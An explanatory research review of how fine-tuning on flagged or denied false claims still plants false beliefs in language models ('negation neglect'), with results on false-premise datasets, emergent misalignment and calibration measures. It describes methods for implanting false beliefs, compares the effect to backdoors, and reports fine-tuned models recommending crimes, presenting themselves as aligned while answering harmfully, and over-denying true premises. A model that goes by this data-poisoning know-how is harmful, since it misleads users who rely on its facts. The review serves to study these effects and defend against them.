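For *Negation Neglect* (2026), Mayne, McKinney and colleagues made up six false claims. One was that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100-metre gold medal at the 2024 Olympics. Another was that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level textbook on the programming language Python. A third was that Brennan Holloway, an invented man, works as a dentist.

The researchers used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on many generated texts that treat a chosen claim as true. They used about 10,000 texts per claim, in various genres. Some of the texts about Sheeran imitated Reddit threads in which users argued over whether he should have spent £4 million on a training facility.

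The researchers then added several sentences of warning before and after each text. *Epistemic Goggles* (Penman, 2026) quotes a warning not to treat "any part of the narrative as an actual account of events". A stricter version, called repeated negations, also had a reminder immediately before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim.

They trained a separate copy of the model on each claim and asked it 50 questions about that claim. Some questions were open-ended, some were fill-in-the-blank, and some tested whether the model was only repeating the claim. The belief rate is the share of answers in which the model treated the claim as true.

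In the main experiment, on the open model Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, the average belief rate was 2.5% before training and 88.6% after training on the flagged texts. Training on the same texts without warnings raised it to 92.4%, so the warnings lowered it by less than four points. Repeated negations did little better. The effect also appeared in Kimi K2.5, GPT-4.1 and a smaller Qwen model.

The model could generally interpret the warnings correctly. When the researchers put the flagged texts in the prompt instead of training the model on them, the belief rate was only 15.3%.

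Models sometimes make mistakes with negation in prompts. Yoon, Lim and colleagues found in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) that when a question was negated, recent models repeated the original answer in 37% to 71% of cases, for example by answering "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?" But such mistakes can't explain why the same texts produced so much more belief when models were trained on them than when the texts were in a prompt.

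### Why the position of the negation matters

Mayne and colleagues tried two other ways of correcting the claims. In one, they added what actually happened to the warnings, such as that Noah Lyles won the race. In the other, they generated new texts that described the claim as a myth and denied it directly, in sentences such as "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold."

| Training texts | Belief rate afterwards |
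|---|---|
| False story, no warning | 92.4% |
| False story with warnings before and after | 88.6% |
| False story with warnings and the true version | 39.9% |
| Claim denied within the sentence (two claims tested) | 0% and 7% |

Giving the true version helped least with the more plausible claims. Denying a claim within the sentence, which Mayne and colleagues call local negation, worked for both claims they tested.

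The 7% was for the claim that Holloway was a dentist. In open-ended answers, the model correctly denied this, but it still tended to write "dentist" when asked to fill in a blank. Thousands of sentences saying that Holloway is not a dentist had linked his name with dentistry, and the model had learned nothing else about him. When the researchers stopped training the model to predict words related to dentistry, the belief rate fell to 1.6%.

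The way fine-tuning works suggests why local negation is so much more effective. The model learns to predict each word of a text from the words before it. If the text starts with a warning and then reports that Sheeran won, the model still has to learn to predict "won". It learns to predict the denial only if the text reports that he "did not win". When a user later asks about the race, the warning is no longer there, but the phrase "did not win" still includes the negation.

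*We should study the analogy between inoculation prompting*, a 2026 forum post, describes a more general problem in which a model trained with a disclaimer can behave as if it had been trained without one, because it learns the content but not the condition attached to it. The post compares this with backdoors, where a model trained to misbehave only after a secret trigger sometimes misbehaves without it.

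Mayne and colleagues also tested four other kinds of label, including descriptions of the claim as fiction and statements that it had a 3% probability of being true. In the smaller Qwen model, belief in the claim still rose from 12.0% to more than 97% with each of them.

### A solution that training abandons

Mayne and colleagues attribute the effect to an inductive bias, a tendency of training to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. They tested this in two phases, using the false claim that Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015.

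1. They trained a model on texts with repeated negations, together with 150 questions about the claim. The answers came from the original model, which had never heard of the eruption and either denied it or didn't mention it.
2. They removed the questions and continued training on the texts alone.

In the first phase, the model learned to predict the texts without coming to believe in the eruption. Its prediction error on new texts of the same kind fell from 2.00 to 1.12, the same drop as without the extra questions, so it could fit the data equally well while rejecting the claim. But in the second phase, its belief in the eruption quickly rose. Training can reach a solution in which the model treats the claim as false, but further training moves the model away from that solution unless something prevents it. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't explain where the bias toward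 believing the claim comes from.

Penman suggests that the warnings may fail because they are short compared with the documents. The results for repeated negations count against this being the main cause, since those texts had warnings before and after every relevant sentence.

In a more informative experiment, which was short and unpublished, the same team put a paragraph describing the claim in the user's message and trained the model to write a whole document about it in reply. They masked the paragraph, so the model read it but was not trained to predict its words. Although the documents were the usual ones, the model did not come to believe the claim at all. This may be because the model could use the claim in the prompt to predict the document, so training did little to store the claim in its weights.

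### Objections and follow-up experiments

Models correctly identify Harry Potter as fictional, although their pretraining data presumably includes a great deal of text that describes his adventures as if they happened. One objection is that if negation neglect were common in pretraining, models should be much more likely to treat him as real. But the data also includes many texts that discuss him as a character in books and films, so models don't have to rely on a warning attached to the story.

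Competing texts can prevent the effect. One of the researchers recalled an unpublished run in which half the documents supported a claim and the other half denied it with local negation. The model's belief in the more outlandish claims ended up near zero. A falsehood in pretraining usually competes with true accounts of the same events, whereas the main experiments gave the model thousands of texts on one false claim.

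Others defended the models' reasoning, arguing that if someone insists at length that Julius Caesar did not invent the spork, a listener may reasonably suspect that somebody thinks he did. But this doesn't explain why training on the two kinds of negation had opposite results, since "The following is false: Sheeran won" and "Sheeran did not win" give a reader the same information.

Retracted scientific papers may be a natural example, because publishers often leave the text online with a notice at the top. In rough early tests, Mayne and colleagues found cases in which a model repeated a retracted finding when asked about the subject, but identified the study as retracted when asked about the study. They couldn't draw a firm conclusion, because the training data may also have included copies from before the retraction.

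The size of the effect outside the main experiments is uncertain. In a forum comment, Ivanov points out that the effect with repeated negations weakens when training takes fewer steps. He expects later studies to find somewhat smaller effects than the first one. Mayne and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights. Varying the size of that set made little difference, but they did not train all the weights.

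Penman tested the effect separately on the much smaller Qwen3-8B, using the original team's documents for some of the claims. The score was the share of answers that identified the claim as fictional, so higher is better.

| Claims | Trained without warnings | Trained with warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Ed Sheeran's medal | 22% | 22% |
| Brennan Holloway's job | 30% | 0% |
| First additional set, 20 training steps | 1% | 1% |
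| Second additional set, 20 training steps | 7% | 12% |

The warnings barely helped here either. The 30% has a margin of error of plus or minus 20 points, so it doesn't show that warnings made things worse. The score is also stricter than a belief rate, because an answer that avoids the claim without calling it fictional doesn't count as a success.

Penman's remedy is a set of small networks that alter the weight updates during fine-tuning so that the model learns the content as fiction. With it, models identified the claims as fictional about 91% of the time, compared with 9% when they had only the written warnings. Preparing the networks for one model and one kind of label took roughly 190 hours of computing on high-end graphics chips.

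An informal experiment tested an easier remedy, which was to reword the warning. A plain statement that the document was false had little effect, but attributing the story to a known fiction author, or having a credible expert deny it, reduced belief significantly. Another forum user objected that the experiment used only one claim, so the model might have learned to disbelieve that claim rather than to heed such warnings in general. The experimenter agreed that this and differences in phrasing explained much of the result. Warnings that mentioned athletics or medals seemed to work better, whoever gave them. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that attribution helps, especially since Mayne and colleagues found that models believed claims labelled as fiction.

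Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, had better results with corrected versions of real posts. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts reported more than 180 arrests for arson in New South Wales, when police had charged 24 people over deliberately lit fires. They trained copies of a Qwen3.5 model on the misleading posts, corrected versions or unrelated text, then asked them for summaries and briefings about the fires. Models trained on the misleading posts produced claims of arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 for the corrected posts and 1 of 36 for the unrelated text. The corrected posts did little or no harm, though the sample is too small to show whether the difference between three and one is real.

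### How corrections are worded in false-premise data

False-premise training differs from these experiments in several ways, most of which make negation neglect less likely. The first is the wording of the corrections.

For FalseQA, Hu and colleagues asked annotators to explain what was wrong with each question and did not accept a bare negation of the premise. They print the explanations for ten randomly chosen test questions. Five contain a negation within the sentence, such as "A spider has no shell." The other five just state the truth, such as "There are only 4 seasons in total." None presents a false claim and then labels it false. Each reply starts with the verdict "tricky question", but the explanation after it is normally true, so a model that forgot the verdict would still have learned a true sentence.

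Local negation helps only if it negates the false premise. When asked "Is a spider's shell helpful to its breath?", the fine-tuned MACAW-11B replied, "A spider's shell is not helpful to its breath." This still implies that spiders have shells, because negating a sentence usually leaves its presuppositions in place. An annotator could make the same mistake, and the training reply would then contain a falsehood that it doesn't negate.

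CREPE is riskier because its annotators wrote out each false presupposition as a statement, separately from the correction. Yu and colleagues used these statements to train models in two ways.

In the first, they trained one model to write corrections and another to write the false presuppositions. The second model learned to produce false statements without any negation, such as "Current is stored in power plants". These statements resemble the unflagged documents in the Sheeran experiment. This training suits a tool that only identifies the false presupposition in a question, but it would be a poor way to train a model that answers users.

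In the second, a single model learned to write both, and each false presupposition began with "It is not the case that". This format falls between a separate warning and local negation, because the negation is in the same sentence as the false claim but the claim itself is repeated word for word. The results for "did not win" therefore don't show that "It is not the case that" is equally safe.

Yu and colleagues did not test whether their models came to believe the presuppositions, but they found that about half of the statements the models offered as false presuppositions were true. Putting "It is not the case that" before one of those true statements produces a false denial, so the models had learned how to phrase a correction better than how to judge what needed correcting.

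### One correction against ten thousand documents

The number of texts differs even more than the wording. Mayne and colleagues used about 10,000 documents for each claim. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) used about as many for each single fact they implanted by the ordinary method in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* FalseQA has one explanation for each training question, and MACAW-11B was trained on the full set three times.

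A model can need many repetitions of even a plain false statement before it ranks the falsehood above the truth. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on sentences such as "The capital of France is Berlin." After 500 such statements per country, two small Qwen models still ranked the true capital higher in 15 of 33 cases. After 1,000, they ranked the false one higher every time. A handful of exposures would probably not reverse a fact that a model has learned well, but they could weaken it. In the smaller model, the true capitals that remained ahead after 500 statements had lost almost all of their lead.

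A model's answers are easier to change when they concern facts it doesn't know. Gekhman and colleagues trained a model on one example of each unknown fact, and it reproduced all of them after 50 passes through the data. Training for that long on a small false-premise dataset could remove much of the protection that comes from having only one text per claim. Penman's two additional sets are also a reason for caution, because after only 20 steps the models there failed to identify the claims as fictional.

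### Training on the answer but not the question

The falsehood in a false-premise example is mainly in the question, and fine-tuning often doesn't train the model to predict the question's words. MACAW and the T5 models that Yu and colleagues used have one part that reads the input and another that writes the output, and they learn only from errors in the output. Developers of chat models commonly leave the words of the user's message out of the training loss, which is called masking.

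The unpublished experiment with the masked paragraph suggests that this matters a great deal. The model did not learn to treat a claim in its prompt as true, even though it trained on a long reply that did. In a correctly labelled false-premise example, the reply contradicts the claim, so the model should be even less likely to learn it.

Masking doesn't prevent the model from learning to accept what is stated in the prompt, though. Sutradhar and Roger deliberately trained a model on documents about thousands of false facts, with each fact stated in a masked prompt. When they then put new false facts in the prompt, the model used them as its own knowledge in 86% of answers to simple questions, compared with 9% before training.

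Correctly labelled false-premise questions should encourage the opposite habit, because the reply rejects the prompt's premise. A false premise marked true would have the same structure as Sutradhar and Roger's examples, in which the prompt contains a falsehood and the reply goes along with it. A few mislabelled questions would provide far less text than their model was trained on, but should push a model in the same direction.

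Masking also stops protecting the model if a web crawler collects the dataset for pretraining. The model would then normally train on every word, including the questions and, in CREPE's case, the false presuppositions written out as statements. There would still be few copies, but a label in a neighbouring column would be a much weaker signal than the warnings that failed in the Sheeran experiment.

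### Which falsehoods are most at risk

Models are more likely to learn some false premises than others, and Mayne and colleagues found the strongest effects for plausible claims. Many premises in FalseQA, such as the sun having eyes, are absurd and contradict what models have already learned. The false premises in Syn-(QA)2 are much more plausible because they are made by swapping names.

Many of the people named in Syn-(QA)2 are also obscure, so their case is more like Holloway's. A reply stating that two little-known officials are not related could teach a model to associate their names. The model might then deny the relationship when asked about it, but name one official when asked to complete a list of the other's relatives. The risk from a single reply is probably small, since thousands of texts about Holloway produced a belief rate of only 7%.

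Hu and colleagues came closest to checking this directly, by asking MACAW-11B about the facts behind five FalseQA test questions. Before training on false-premise questions, the model answered that tigers lay eggs. After training, it answered that they don't, and none of its other four answers endorsed the false premise either. But these five questions were not in the training data, so the check doesn't show whether the model learned the falsehoods in its training questions. Nobody appears to have tested that by training a model on correctly labelled false-premise questions and then asking it about the same premises.

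Negation neglect can help when an annotation is wrong. Suppose two actors are cousins, but an annotator marks the relationship as false and writes "They are not related." A model that neglected the negation would correctly learn that they are related, while one that learned the sentence as written would learn a falsehood. The wording that best protects a model from negation neglect therefore also makes it more likely to learn a wrong correction.

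## Does training on false statements make a model less reliable on other subjects?

A model trained on false statements may learn those particular falsehoods, and it may also become less truthful about subjects that the training never touched. Researchers have produced both effects, but nearly always with thousands of texts that were all wrong about the same thing or in the same field. By contrast, a false-premise dataset contains few annotation errors, and these mostly appear once, among many correct examples.

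### Implanting a false claim

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) tested how deeply a model can absorb a falsehood. The researchers used a three-step version of synthetic document fine-tuning to implant 24 false claims, usually one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

1. The researchers describe a world in which the claim is true, with supporting evidence and consequences.
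2. A language model turns the description into 40,000 documents, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and then revises them.
3. The researchers fine-tune the target model on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. Each false document starts with a marker. Without the marker and the web pages, the model tended to mention the claim in reply to unrelated questions.

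They judged how deeply the model believed the claim by whether it used the claim in related reasoning, whether it stuck to the claim when challenged, and whether its internal states resembled those for true statements.

The tests of related reasoning used tasks that depended on the implanted claim without stating it. For example, the model trained on a false claim about cakes had to write code for a smart oven and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. The models generally followed the implanted claim, except when it was absurd. Training on a false law of gravity even changed one model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

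The beliefs also survived most challenges. Telling a model that its training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles lowered its belief only slightly. In debates with a second model that pointed out contradictions, the trained models often argued back. Longer reasoning made almost no difference in Qwen3-32B. In one case, its reasoning mentioned that 350°F is common advice, but its answer was still 450°F. A model that had only been prompted to believe a claim often gave it up under the same pressure.

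For the internal test, Slocum and colleagues used probes, simple classifiers meant to tell true statements from false ones using a model's internal states. Ordinary probes classified most of the implanted claims as true and the real facts they replaced as false. Stricter probes, trained to find any difference between implanted falsehoods and genuine facts, detected most of the falsehoods and missed only the most plausible ones, which concerned recent events.

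Plausibility mattered in the other tests too. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but recognised it as wrong when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Most false premises in Syn-(QA)2 are plausible enough for a model to absorb, but the small amount of text makes this much less likely.

### How much text it takes

Slocum and colleagues varied the number of training documents about a single false claim from 500 to 40,000. Models typically came to believe the claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. By comparison, a 5% miss rate would leave 41 wrong labels in Syn-(QA)2. If each wrong denial were about 13 tokens long, three training passes would include about 1,600 tokens of false text, spread over 41 claims.

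But a model needs far less than a million tokens to learn to repeat an answer. Gekhman and colleagues taught a model facts it didn't know with only one example of each, repeated over many passes. The additional text matters more for teaching the model to reason with the answer. When Slocum and colleagues replaced their varied documents with paraphrases of one description, the model answered direct questions about as well but did much worse on related reasoning. A wrong label repeats the same words in every pass, so a model would probably learn to give the wrong answer to similar questions without using it elsewhere.

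They also tried training on conversations, which are closer in format to false-premise data. In one, the assistant calls 450°F "not a suggestion, but an established technical protocol". Training on both sides of such conversations implanted the claim as effectively as training on documents did. Masking the user's words, which is standard practice, reduced belief in the claim but did not prevent it, because the assistant's replies still contained the falsehood.

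### Telling real things from invented ones

Training on one false fact can make a model more likely to treat other nonexistent things as real. Sutradhar and Roger tested 25 copies of Qwen3-8B, each trained on 10,000 documents about a different false fact. Their test, taken from *Grafting* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026), gives the model the text "Is orrenite real or fictional? It is" and compares the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" as the next word.

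The test had 24 pairs like orrenite, an invented mineral, and olivine, a real one. Another 24 pairs matched famous fictions with real things, such as Hogwarts with Eton College. The table gives the average probability of "real". Its figures for real things come from the pairs with invented names.

| Model | Real things | Invented things | Famous fictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.6% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
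| Trained on one false fact | 96.3% | 34.3% | 6.3% |
| Trained on many facts, each stated in the prompt | 95.8% | 11.6% | 0.9% |

The average for real things minus the average for invented ones was 0.938 for the original model and 0.620 after training on one false fact. The models still recognised real things, and their scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning did not measurably change, so those tests would not have revealed the problem.

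This change is the opposite of the false denials that followed training on FalseQA and Cancer-Myth, because a model that readily accepts invented things is more likely to endorse a false premise than to deny a true one. The models also did not clearly become more confident. An average of 34% means that they had mostly become less certain of correct answers, though they may have considered some of the invented things almost certainly real.

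The cause may be the many invented people and institutions in synthetic documents rather than the central falsehood. A model that learns to predict these documents may learn to treat unfamiliar names as real. Højmark and Scheurer (2026), in *Practical Learnings from Synthetic Document Finetuning*, found 439,000 mentions of a "Sarah Chen" in documents they had generated. Sutradhar and Roger did not compare their models with copies trained on as many synthetic documents about a true fact, which would have tested this explanation.

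The researchers looked for signs of disbelief inside the models using a Jacobian lens, a tool that translates a model's internal state into the words it most strongly favours. They counted how many of the top ten words meant something like "false" or "wrong". The original model averaged 0.53 such words when it read a false fact and 0.007 when it read a true one. A copy trained on one false fact averaged 0.006 on that fact but 0.32 on false facts implanted in other copies. The internal signal for falsehood had almost disappeared for the fact it was trained on, and was weaker but still present for the others.

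A small additional experiment came closer to the number of errors in a real dataset. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 40 documents, one for each of 40 false facts, with the fact stated in the prompt. According to their table, the model then adopted new false facts from the prompt as its own knowledge in 21% of answers, up from 8%. The text gives 8% as the rate after this training, which would mean no change. Even if the table is right, the result may not apply to a false-premise dataset, because all 40 documents supported the claim in the prompt, whereas most replies to false premises in such a dataset reject it.

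### Doubting true statements

*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, a forum post, reports a broader loss in two Llama 3 models. The experimenter trained each copy of the models on one of three falsehoods, with 40,000 to 80,000 documents per falsehood. A probe then estimated how strongly each model represented 40 simple statements as true. These included a true statement that the Great Wall of China is in China and a false one that Shakespeare wrote *The Hunger Games*. The results for the larger model, which has 8 billion parameters, include three comparison datasets without an implanted falsehood.

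| Training data | True statements | False statements |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Wrong instructions for baking cakes | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| A nonexistent dwarf planet | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Mathematics that depends on location | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| Conversations about booking trips | 0.91 | 0.04 |
| Ordinary assistant conversations | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.80 | 0.05 |

Training on falsehoods narrowed the gap between true and false statements by 0.15 on average. But training on the ordinary mathematics problems narrowed it by 0.13, so a change of subject or style can have nearly the same effect. The post's conclusion that false facts specifically weaken the distinction is stronger than this comparison supports.

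In the larger model, the gap between true and false statements narrowed almost entirely because true statements looked less true. That would make a model less confident about facts, but it wouldn't make it assert falsehoods more firmly. In the smaller, 3-billion-parameter model, the average for false statements did rise, from 0.08 to between 0.14 and 0.18. These values are still low, and the test had too few statements to show which kinds of falsehood were affected.

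The falsehoods also spread less in the larger model. Training on the wrong baking instructions raised its belief in them by 0.38, but its average belief in their likely consequences fell by 0.02. In the smaller model, belief in the consequences rose by 0.27. If this pattern holds for other models, a larger one may learn a wrong label without much change to its other beliefs.

### Damage from the training method

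Training a finished chat model on documents has some side effects whether or not the documents are true. Højmark and Scheurer usually train on about 9,600 documents, or 20.5 million tokens. After this training, 2% to 10% of replies from gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, could trail off into gibberish. Højmark and Scheurer suspect that the model had partly unlearned how to end a reply, because the documents aren't formatted as conversations. Kimi K2.5, another open model, almost never had this problem.

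Tests of instruction-following and general knowledge also showed losses. However, another researcher reported in the comments that a Nemotron 3 model learned implanted facts without losing any capability when document training came before chat training. This suggests the order of training can matter more than the falsehoods.

*Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, by a team at the research group Arcadia Alignment, examines models that researchers have deliberately given a fault to study it. Most did well on a standard knowledge test but followed instructions less reliably than the models they came from. Some of the Qwen models were trained on synthetic documents about a fictional AI model and laboratory, and they mentioned one or the other in 15.2% of 18,584 replies.

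In a sample of 300 of those replies, 41% had no connection to the user's question, and about half of these also presented the planted fault as a documented fact. That is roughly 3% of all replies. One commenter thought the evidence of general damage was weak, arguing that the models were about as good at being assistants as before and only mentioned their planted behaviour too often. Even if that is right, the models were still stating fiction as fact in reply to unrelated questions.

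### Wrong answers and bad advice

Training a model on wrong answers in one field can change its behaviour in others, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on advice in eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and science. For each field, they generated 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers.

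After training on wrong advice about cars, the model responded to a user who wanted quick ways to make money by suggesting bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Every set of wrong answers caused misalignment, while correct answers to the same questions did not, which rules out the subject and the question format as causes. Subtly wrong answers did slightly more harm than absurd ones, which is a concern because annotation errors are rarely absurd.

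The researchers also trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, by rewarding it for wrong answers. It became misaligned too, although a reward contains much less information than an example answer. They took this as a sign that the training strengthens something the model already has.

The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, to compare that activity before and after fine-tuning. They found ten features that strongly controlled misalignment. The most important was associated with toxic characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Training on consistently wrong answers therefore seems to move a model towards a kind of character it learned in pretraining, and that character affects its answers on every subject.

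A few scattered wrong labels fit such a character poorly, because most of the surrounding answers are right. When Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers, the degree of misalignment depended on the share of incorrect ones. Another model, which had become misaligned through training on insecure code, recovered fully after training on 200 harmless examples. In that case the harmless examples came after the bad ones instead of being mixed with them, but the result suggests that a small number of good examples can counteract bad ones.

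Another difference is that they measured misalignment rather than confident errors. They used 44 prompts and counted replies that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Such replies could become more common without an increase in factual mistakes, and the reverse is also possible.

Asking the model whether it had changed would not be enough either. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data, including bad medical advice. Some of the resulting models behaved badly and described themselves as misaligned, but others produced harmful answers while identifying as aligned AI systems.

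### When bad data does little harm

Fine-tuning on human-written material has been less harmful than fine-tuning on generated question-and-answer pairs. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the likely origins of the features behind emergent misalignment and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on generated instructions and responses with the same content did.

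Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues also found weaker effects with human-written data, which caused broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. FalseQA is human-written but uses the riskier format, questions with answers, so these results don't show how harmful its errors would be.

Less accurate training data can produce a more accurate model. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) trained three models, with about 7 billion parameters each, to write biographies, plot summaries and medical definitions. It compared training on claims from Wikipedia with training on claims that each model had generated itself, keeping the number of claims per training text the same. The table shows the percentage of claims in the models' new biographies that Wikipedia supported.

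| Claims used for training | Mistral | Gemma | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6 | 25.5 | 31.6 |
| From Wikipedia | 54.9 | 36.2 | 32.9 |
| The model's own, selected at random | 53.4 | 43.3 | 42.2 |
| The model's own, supported by Wikipedia | 69.5 | 57.8 | 60.5 |
| The model's own, classified as true by a probe | 76.6 | 62.1 | 65.9 |

Training on randomly selected claims from the model produced higher accuracy than training on claims from Wikipedia in six of nine comparisons across the three kinds of text. Most of the randomly selected biography claims were probably unsupported, since only 25% to 32% of the claims in the original models' biographies had support. The models improved partly by saying less. After training on its own random claims, Mistral made about 12 claims per biography, down from 63, and declined more than a quarter of the requests.

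Still, the comparison with Wikipedia suggests that the effect of a false statement depends on whether it is new to the model. Training a model on its own errors changes it little, because it would already produce them, while training on an accurate but unfamiliar fact can disrupt what it has already learned. A wrong label may therefore do less harm if it matches a mistake the model already makes than if it contradicts something the model gets right, although a matching label would make the mistake harder to correct.

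### A few wrong labels among many right ones

The experiments on false claims and bad advice differ from annotation errors in both the total amount of false data and how often each falsehood appears. The last row uses the assumed 5% miss rate.

| Training material | False texts | Texts per falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| One implanted claim (Slocum and colleagues) | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| One false fact (Sutradhar and Roger) | 10,000 | 10,000 |
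| Wrong advice in one field (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues) | 6,000 | Mostly 1 |
| Single-hop half of Syn-(QA)2 | 41 of 2,330 | 1 |

The bad-advice experiments show that training can change a model broadly without repeating the same falsehood. But every answer in those datasets was wrong, whereas fewer than 2% of the labels in the last row were.

Research on label noise (wrong labels in training data) is closer to the case of scattered errors. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) describes Li and Sen's comparison of wrong labels, grammatical errors and typing errors in three families of language models. Wrong labels reduced performance the most. The paper also cites a different study, on finding names in text, in which methods that adjusted for the errors gained only 0.8 to 2.0 points even when 15% to 40% of the annotations were wrong.

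These studies mainly concern tasks in which a model chooses from a few labels. FalseQA's two verdicts are such labels, but its written corrections can add new falsehoods. A model's performance also reveals little about its confidence. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) measures Qwen3-4B's truthfulness, hallucination and how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy after fine-tuning, but it examines how to preserve a model's earlier abilities rather than how wrong labels affect them.

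A simple calculation suggests that scattered labelling errors could shift a model's confidence by a few percentage points on premises it can't judge. Half the questions in the single-hop part of Syn-(QA)2 are labelled "false premise", so a model that couldn't distinguish the questions, and didn't memorise them, would learn to give each premise a 50% chance of being false. With 41 of those labels wrong, only 1,124 of the 2,330 premises, or 48.2%, would really be false, and the model would overestimate the chance by 1.8 percentage points. If 9.6% of the pairs were wrong, as in the independent check of MultiHoax, the overestimate would still be only about 5 points.

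The calculation assumes that the errors are spread evenly. If they cluster in one subject, a model can learn to deny premises about that subject, much as Qwen2.5-7B did with cancer. Many of the errors in the MultiHoax check were in geography and none were in education, so training on the unrepaired version could make a model too ready to deny premises about geography.

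## How could the effect be measured?

Nobody appears to have put different numbers of wrong labels into a false-premise dataset, trained models on each version and compared how confident the models were in their errors. Such an experiment would first need a way to count confident errors, because the usual calibration measures can improve while those errors become more common.

### Five measures

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gives its confidence in each answer. It is 95% confident in 20 answers, 18 of which are right, and 60% confident in the other 80, 32 of which are right, so its accuracy is 50%.

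Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence, often ten groups of equal width, and weight the gap in each group by the group's size:

ECE = sum over groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

The 20% of answers given at 95% confidence are 90% accurate, a gap of 5 points, and the 80% given at 60% confidence are 40% accurate, a gap of 20 points. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by each group's share of the answers, or 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.17. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0.

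The Brier score works on single answers, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

At 95% confidence, a right answer adds 0.0025 and a wrong one adds 0.9025. At 60%, they add 0.16 and 0.36. The average over all 100 answers is 0.24. A model that gave 50% confidence to every answer would score 0.25, so this model does barely better.

AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

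AUROC = (pairs where the right answer has higher confidence + half of the tied pairs) ÷ all pairs

Pairing each right answer in the example with each wrong one gives 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 864 pairs, and 1,572 are ties, which count as half. AUROC is therefore (864 + 786) ÷ 2,500 = 0.66, compared with 0.5 for assigning confidence at random. AUROC depends only on how the confidence scores are ranked, so a model that assigned 98% confidence to every wrong answer and 99% to every right one would score a perfect 1.

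The confident-error rate is the share of all answers that are wrong and given with at least 90% confidence. Here it is 2 in 100, or 2%.

Now suppose that training makes the model both more accurate and more confident.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers at 95% confidence | 20 (18 right) | 80 (68 right) |
| Answers at 60% confidence | 80 (32 right) | 20 (10 right) |
| Accuracy | 50% | 78% |
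| ECE | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| AUROC | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Confident-error rate | 2% | 12% |

Accuracy, ECE and the Brier score all improve and AUROC stays the same, yet the user gets six times as many confident errors, 12 instead of 2. Most of the increase comes from the model giving four times as many confident answers. If confident answers had stayed 90% accurate, there would have been 8 errors. The share of confident answers that are wrong, which rises from 10% to 15%, is therefore worth reporting as well.

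The fifth measure, the false-denial rate, is the share of true-premise questions whose premise the model denies. The rate depends on what counts as a denial. When Wang and colleagues optimised Gemini 3 Flash's prompt on false-premise questions from Cancer-Myth, 15% of its replies to true-premise questions got the lowest score, and another 60% got a 2, for replies dominated by unnecessary scepticism. The false-denial rate is 15% if only the lowest score counts as a denial and 75% if a 2 also counts, so researchers should choose the definition before they see the results.

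### Getting a number for confidence

The easiest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for a percentage. However, according to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when asked this way, whether or not they are right. For such a model, the confident-error rate is almost the same as the ordinary error rate, and training can hardly raise its stated confidence further.

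A finer reading is possible if the model expresses its confidence as a single digit *d* from 0 to 9, where 9 stands for 90–100%. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the probability of each digit, P(*d*), instead of only the digit the model writes:

confidence = sum over digits of P(*d*) × (*d* ÷ 10 + 0.05)

If the model gives "9" a probability of 0.6 and "7" a probability of 0.4, its confidence is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.87. This value can change even if the model always writes "9".

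Researchers can also measure confidence using the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens (words or parts of words) in its answer. Most answers have several tokens, so *Same Answer, Different Confidence* takes the geometric mean of their probabilities, which keeps long answers from scoring lower just for being long. For example, two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 give a score of √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6.

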